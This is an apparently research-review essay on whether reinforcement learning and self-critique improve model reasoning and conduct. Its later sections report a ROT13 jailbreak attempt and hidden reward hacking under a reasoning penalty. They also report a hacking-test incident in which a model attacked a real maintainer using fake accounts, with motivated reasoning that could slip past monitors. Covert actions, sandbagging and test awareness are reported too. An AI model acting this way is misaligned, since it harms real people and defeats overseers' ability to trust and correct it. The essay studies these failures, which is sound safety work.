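The starting model may matter more than the number of steps. Hu and colleagues describe experiments with artificial tasks in which reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only if fine-tuning had first taught it the component skills, which it then learned to combine. A model fine-tuned on complete solutions instead did not generalise this way. A new combination of old skills can be a real gain.

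In distillation, by contrast, a model learns from a stronger model's solutions instead of its own attempts. A Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every value of k that Yue and colleagues tested.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Pass@k doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an unfinished one. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) separated the two in 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Yang compared each model with the one it was trained from, which already wrote long reasoning before answering.

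Let f be the share of attempts that finish within the token limit, and r the share of finished attempts that are right. Accuracy is f × r, and the change in accuracy has two parts:

finishing = (f_trained − f_base) × r_trained

reliability = f_base × (r_trained − r_base)

Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for an accuracy of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 18 points come from finishing more attempts and 6 from getting more of the finished ones right.

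Each model attempted each problem eight times. The third part, reach, comes from the trained model's accuracy on problems that the base model finished every time but always got wrong. These problems don't count towards the other two parts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so to allow for bad luck, Yang subtracted the base model's accuracy on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

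With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether the model finished its answer accounted for 82% of the changes in score, including some losses. Yang then gave the base models 64,000 tokens for the problems on which training had helped at 4,000. Their accuracy on these problems rose from 44% to 80%, compared with 68% for the trained models. So the base models had mostly lacked tokens, not the ability to solve the problems.

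When the base model has enough room to finish, however, the gains come mostly from reliability. Sixteen of the models had trained with limits at which their base models finished at least 93% of physics attempts. At those limits, reliability rose in all 16 and added 3.2 points on average, while finishing added 0.2. In a sample of 40 problems on which a trained model had done better, 12 differed only in the form of the answer or its grading. But when a more lenient judge regraded the answers, the reliability gain shrank by only about 8%, so most of it seems to be real.

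Reach averaged 0.3 points at the training limits on the main physics set, and was at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. The base model got further attempts at 121 of these and solved 87. In other cases, the difference between the models disappeared when both tried again, or was only in the form of the answer. After these checks, only five of the 144 cases remained in which the base model had got the physics itself wrong every time.

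A language model also looked for the steps that made the trained models' solutions succeed. It found 26 decisive steps in the problems that the base model solved one to four times out of eight, and all of them also appeared in the base model's own attempts. In 17 cases, even the base model's wrong solutions contained the step but did not follow it through. Following these steps through better is a gain in reasoning, even though the steps themselves are not new.

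Yang doesn't count a trained model's success as reach if the base model never solved the problem but ran out of tokens on even one attempt. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most models, and about a third where the base model often hit the limit. Counting them would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points but leave every other model checked at 2 or below. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five physics cases that held up. These results modestly support its developers' claim, although longer training barely predicted greater reach across 16 models.

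In a small experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics. Repeated practice on 60 hard problems raised its success rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not help with other hard problems. Ordinary training raised its score on new problems from 16% to 26%, mostly because the model finished more of them. This training also halved its use of words such as "wait" and "actually", without making the model less reliable on problems it finished both before and after training. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that much reflection only confirms an existing answer.

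### Answers that the grader can find

In small models, much of an early gain can come from formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, graded each answer in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer inside the markers that the training rewarded, while lenient grading accepted the right answer in any form. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

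| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After a short run of reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with internal features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Accuracy more than tripled under strict scoring but rose by about three points under lenient scoring, a change well within the margin of error. The model had already been finding many of the answers, but the strict grader had marked them wrong.

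For the last row, Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into features people can often interpret. The features that training strengthened mostly responded to formatting, such as the start of a new step, line breaks and mathematical symbols. Adding these features to the untrained model's vectors reproduced the effect of training without changing any weights.

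Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% before training to 40.8%, and 98% of answers had the markers. The markers can't explain the 10.8-point gain, because lenient grading ignores them.

Worked examples in the prompt, which show the model what a solution looks like, also brought out existing ability. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they raised an untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved. On MATH-500, which contains harder competition problems, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%.

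### Changing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find which tokens accounted for the gain, they generated text with the base model but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

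They also tried simpler changes to the base model:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's top choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Insert "Wait" and "Re" by fixed rules | 2.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

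The trained model almost always opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start its answer with just the first word, "Alright", produced 35% of the gain. The word has no mathematical content, but it probably makes the base model write a different kind of text, in which it works through the problem more fully.

The remaining gain was harder to imitate. The trained model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by rule made the base model perform much worse. One rule added it whenever a section heading followed a formula, whether or not anything needed checking. In one successful response, the trained model wrote "Wait" after reaching a total of 809, then checked for double-counting. The timing seems to matter more than the word, though the rules were crude and a better way of choosing when to insert it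 might work.

In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the changes replaced one ordinary word with another, not with a reflective word. The responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 changes in each. The paper's subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", therefore understates how much help the base model received. Each change also affects everything the base model writes after it.

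Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple form of sharpening, sampling whole responses from the base model in a way that favoured those to which it already assigned high probability. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model, and did not beat ordinary greedy decoding on AIME overall. Sharpening was not enough to match the trained model, at least with this method and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

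With 256 attempts, the mixed text also solved more of the AIME problems (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%). The lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but the lead over the base model could be chance. So the trained model's choices can be useful without the usual loss of variety.

### When random rewards raise scores

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, because right and wrong attempts are equally likely to earn them. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

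Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, which means that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether they could complete it word for word:

| Model | Test | Problems completed exactly | Right answers from the partial problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
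| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A model can't work out the answer to a question it hasn't fully read, so Qwen had almost certainly memorised many of these problems. Training with a useless reward might make those memories easier to retrieve.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains. However, the new problems are long sums, which differ from competition problems in more than being new, so the comparison doesn't rule out other causes.

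Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from an artificially low starting score. The official chat template, which marks where a user's question ends and the answer begins, greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the improvement only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

Another proposed mechanism is clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on how far an update can change a token's probability. Clipping may favour habits the model already has, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. It also argues that its training problems were absent from Qwen's listed training sources, but the model could still have memorised the test problems.

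*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further by removing the problems from training. A version of OLMo-2 was told to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, but was given random tokens instead of a problem. Coin tosses set the rewards. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best result, though a typical run may gain less. The outcome was very different when the model received the random tokens without the instruction, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Since the model had no mathematics to learn from, the training must have strengthened a way of responding that the instruction brought out.

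Memorisation and better formatting can both contribute, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Either way, an improvement on an old test doesn't prove that a reward was informative. This also applies to the MATH-500 gain that Zuo and colleagues obtained from majority votes, because they used the same Qwen model. A fair test would compare majority votes with random rewards in the same set-up, using problems written after the model's pretraining.

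### Proofs of open problems

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

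Other long-standing problems were solved in the same months. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October, the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

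These systems produced correct reasoning that people had not found, which better-shaped output can't explain. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, however well the model presents it. The models could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none was known, and a model can't reach a valid proof by guessing a number, as it can an AIME answer.

The proofs also show the limits of asking whether a base model could have produced the same text. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof in one attempt is about 1 in 10³⁰. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the chance is 37%. The base model was capable of every step, but only the trained model could find the proof in practice. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would include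 a correct solution. Making each step more reliable can therefore let a model solve long problems that it couldn't solve in practice before.

But the proofs don't show how much self-generated signals, such as a model's criticism of its own work, contributed to the success, because other factors may also have contributed. Lean provides an outside check that can identify failed attempts. People also took part. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The models had also learned from human mathematics in pretraining, and the Navier–Stokes result used an enormous search.

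To measure that contribution, researchers would have to train two copies of one base model on the same open-ended set of theorems with equal computation. One copy would learn from Lean's checks of its proofs, and the other only from its own judgments of its proofs. The researchers would then use Lean to check both copies' proofs of theorems that neither had seen.

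## Does self-criticism make a model's conduct more careful?

There is no equivalent of Lean, the proof checker, for checking whether a model should help someone get into a neighbour's wifi network. People disagree about such requests, and the right reply can depend on who is asking and why. Developers have nonetheless used self-criticism to train models' conduct since 2022, usually by giving the model written principles to judge its replies against.

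A model's conduct is more careful if it gives fewer harmful replies without refusing more harmless requests. Refusals matter because a model that refused every request would never give a harmful reply, but it would be useless. The model's actions must also be more careful, not just its explanations. A model may explain well why an act is wrong and do it anyway, or it may act on its reasons in familiar situations but not in new ones.

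### Criticism against a written principle

The usual way to train conduct in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the replies this model scores highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements about harm with a model's judgements, guided by 16 written principles.

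The starting model had learned from human feedback only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed prompt to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After another prompt to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

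Bai and colleagues had a model critique and revise its replies to about 183,000 requests meant to provoke harmful ones. Each reply went through four rounds of critique and revision, with a principle drawn at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests and the revised replies, leaving out the critiques and mixing in ordinary helpful replies.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to a request. Another language model reads a principle and judges which reply fits it better. If it gives the first reply a probability of 0.8, that number becomes a training target for a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. People still provided about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, but only models compared replies for harm.

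Crowd workers found the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections instead of giving evasive replies. This was an important result in 2022 because a short list of principles had replaced tens of thousands of human labels.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favoured the new method. They told the crowd workers to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged the question. The older model had learned from workers who chose the more harmless reply, which probably taught it to be evasive. Too much training also made the new model's replies harsh or formulaic, such as when it told many users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

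The criticism may have contributed little. When Bai and colleagues asked for a revision without a critique, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first replies. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the instruction to remove harmful content, much as fuller instructions explained some of Self-Refine's gains.

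Chain-of-thought reasoning made the larger models noticeably better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless reply in a test of 438 pairs. But it also made the judging model assign a probability close to 100% to each reply it picked. Bai and colleagues had to limit these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because the replies of the model trained on them otherwise became more extreme.

The extra thinking happens during training, and the trained model then answers at once, without first criticising its reply. Yu and colleagues similarly trained a model to give directly the answers that a slower method had produced.

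### Choosing the rules before answering

Constitutional AI needs a model that already follows instructions. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, began with the untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and combined written principles with Self-Instruct. Their method, Self-Align, has four stages:

1. LLaMA writes new instructions from 175 human-written ones, as in Self-Instruct. Another 20 prompts steer it towards questions that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer reliably, such as those about future events.
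2. LLaMA answers the instructions with 16 principles and five worked examples in its prompt. Before each answer, it writes "internal thoughts" about which principles apply.
3. Fine-tuning trains LLaMA on the instructions and answers, without the principles, examples or thoughts.
4. A prompt asks the resulting model for long, detailed answers, and further training makes these its normal style.

In one worked example, a user asks the model who is president of the United States in 2025. In its thoughts, the model notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks out the rules on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. It then explains that it can't know and gives the information it has.

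In Constitutional AI, the model writes a reply and then looks for faults in it. In Self-Align, the model chooses which principles apply before it replies, and no separate step judges the finished reply. Self-Align used fewer than 300 lines of human writing. Sun and colleagues report that the resulting assistant, Dromedary, beat Alpaca and one of OpenAI's models on some benchmarks. Dromedary also did better on tests of conduct than the original LLaMA did with all the principles in its prompt, so training did more than shorten the prompt.

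Self-Align built directly on Self-Instruct and had a similar weakness. The model wrote the questions, chose which rules applied and wrote the answers, so a wrong choice of rule could go straight into the training data. The fourth stage changed the form of the answers more than the model's judgement. Sun and colleagues added it because the answers were too short or recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question.

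### Reasoning about a policy before each answer

Deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning that Constitutional AI and Self-Align remove. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used this method to train its o-series reasoning models, including o1.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model a request along with the relevant part of its safety policy, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that can also read the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers, so the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without being shown it. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

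This resembles self-distillation with a solution hidden from the student, which Kim and colleagues found could hurt a model's performance on new problems. But a policy, unlike a solution, stays the same from one request to the next, so memorising it is useful.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes in ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The user asks for a reply in plain text and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, which is a request for untraceable payments to keep the police from finding the user. It classifies the coding as probably an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses. The intermediate text plausibly contributes to the refusal, since the request reveals nothing harmful until the model decodes it.

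OpenAI compared o1 with its GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On StrongREJECT, a set of attempts to trick models into harmful replies, o1 resisted more often than the others. It also refused fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, which is good evidence that it wasn't just refusing more requests of every kind. However, o1 differed from the other models in general reasoning ability as well as safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the policy reasoning contributed.

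### Can a model tell which of its replies is better?

A model that corrects its conduct through judgement should recognise when its revised reply is better. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The test questions came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and their text doesn't contain enough information to answer them, so any answer that names one group is wrong. Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer to 58.6% of the questions about age. A prompt not to rely on stereotypes raised this to 87.0%, and with chain of thought it reached 99.3%. On RealToxicity, which measures offensive language, the same kind of prompt lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.043, and feedback from a larger model lowered it to 0.022.

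Liu and colleagues then gave the model two of its replies from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. Its revisions had reduced toxicity more often than it answered this question correctly. On BBQ, they asked it to name the group a stereotype targeted. Self-correction made it worse at this for four of six kinds of bias. They conclude that moral self-correction relies on shallow associations between words.

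The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Two replies drawn at random from a series may be almost equally mild, so a wrong choice between them may not reveal much. Naming the target of a stereotype is also a different skill from avoiding the stereotype. And the models were small, while Bai and colleagues found that larger models judged harm better.

A more basic problem with the BBQ scores is that "Unknown" is the right answer to every question Liu and colleagues used, so a model could score 100% by always choosing it. To show that a model had become more careful, they would also have needed questions in which the text identifies the person, where always choosing "Unknown" would lower the score.

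### Good reasons and bad actions

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which training a model's written reasoning did not improve its actions. A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the written reasoning. If the reasoning guided the actions, training it should have improved them.

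Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives details of the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

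If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought its conduct was improving. Dragan and Popa give this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

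In a more serious case, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test ran with real internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

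The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by recreating the situation without internet access. Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary just before the attack, inserting up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. They then let one copy of the model continue the task and asked another copy whether an attack would harm anyone.

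After about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. The summary could therefore change what the model did, but an explicit order worked far better than evidence of harm.

Five of the six other models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

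The models that attacked may have overlooked the harm rather than considered and disregarded it. Depending on the model, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of their attacks. The statements came from separate copies that were asked directly, and a direct question prompts a model to consider something it may never think of while working on a difficult task. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the model answer the question first and then continue the task with its answer in view.

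When Mythos 5 did consider the maintainer, it often argued badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, though the evidence for this had not grown stronger.

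The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", which De Neys also describes in people. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer really was human, and a bad argument is harder to spot when its conclusion is true. But together with the continued attacks, it is strong evidence that the task was shaping the reasons. Cox and colleagues' smaller models also produced reasons to fit an answer that was already set.

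This kind of reasoning also makes a model harder to supervise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's arguments made its actions look acceptable.

### Whether it holds in new situations

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a harder test of deliberative alignment, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a policy against scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

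*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that deliberative alignment training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. The evaluations differed from the training tasks, so the policy reasoning carried over to new situations to some extent. Apollo Research argues that such training should also work when a model doesn't suspect a test, and when it already has bad goals. But the study's results suggest that part of the improvement came from models recognising that they were being tested, and that hidden goals can survive the training.

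Later training can also undo some of the benefit. In a draft section of the paper, the researchers gave the improved o4-mini further training to raise its abilities. Before this training, the model never deliberately did badly in 600 attempts at a test where it could gain by doing so. Afterwards it did so in 14 attempts, and its reasoning didn't mention the policy in any of them. The researchers left the section out of the final paper because they hadn't had time to check the findings fully.

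Training a model to reason about policy can leave older behavior in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to imitate policy reasoning written by seven reasoning models. The smaller models still gave some unsafe replies, often after reasoning. When they answered the same request eight times, more than half of the replies were safe for many of the requests that had first drawn an unsafe one.

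To find the source of the unsafe replies, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained model with the same model before training. For a reply r, they calculated

similarity(r) = (h_trained · h_base) / (‖h_trained‖ ‖h_base‖),

where h is the internal vector at the reply's last token in each version of the model. Unsafe replies tended to score higher, which suggests that they came from habits the training had not replaced. Choosing the reply with the lowest similarity out of eight cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful requests. It also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by 8% and 11%.

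When Pathmanathan and Huang chose the reply with the highest self-certainty, the confidence measure that Intuitor uses as a reward, attacks succeeded 46% to 87% more often than with a single reply. The models' confidence was apparently highest when they reverted to their old behavior, so training them to be more confident could make their conduct worse.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour in the July incident was a one-off. They placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also recorded the main reason that each model's reasoning gave when it stopped short:

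| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
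| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no way to succeed, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have carried out the attack. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its output correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated.

The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, and their stated reasons are the right ones. But they also suspected a test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. They advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously even when a model has said that its surroundings are simulated, as Mythos 5 said of a real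 person.
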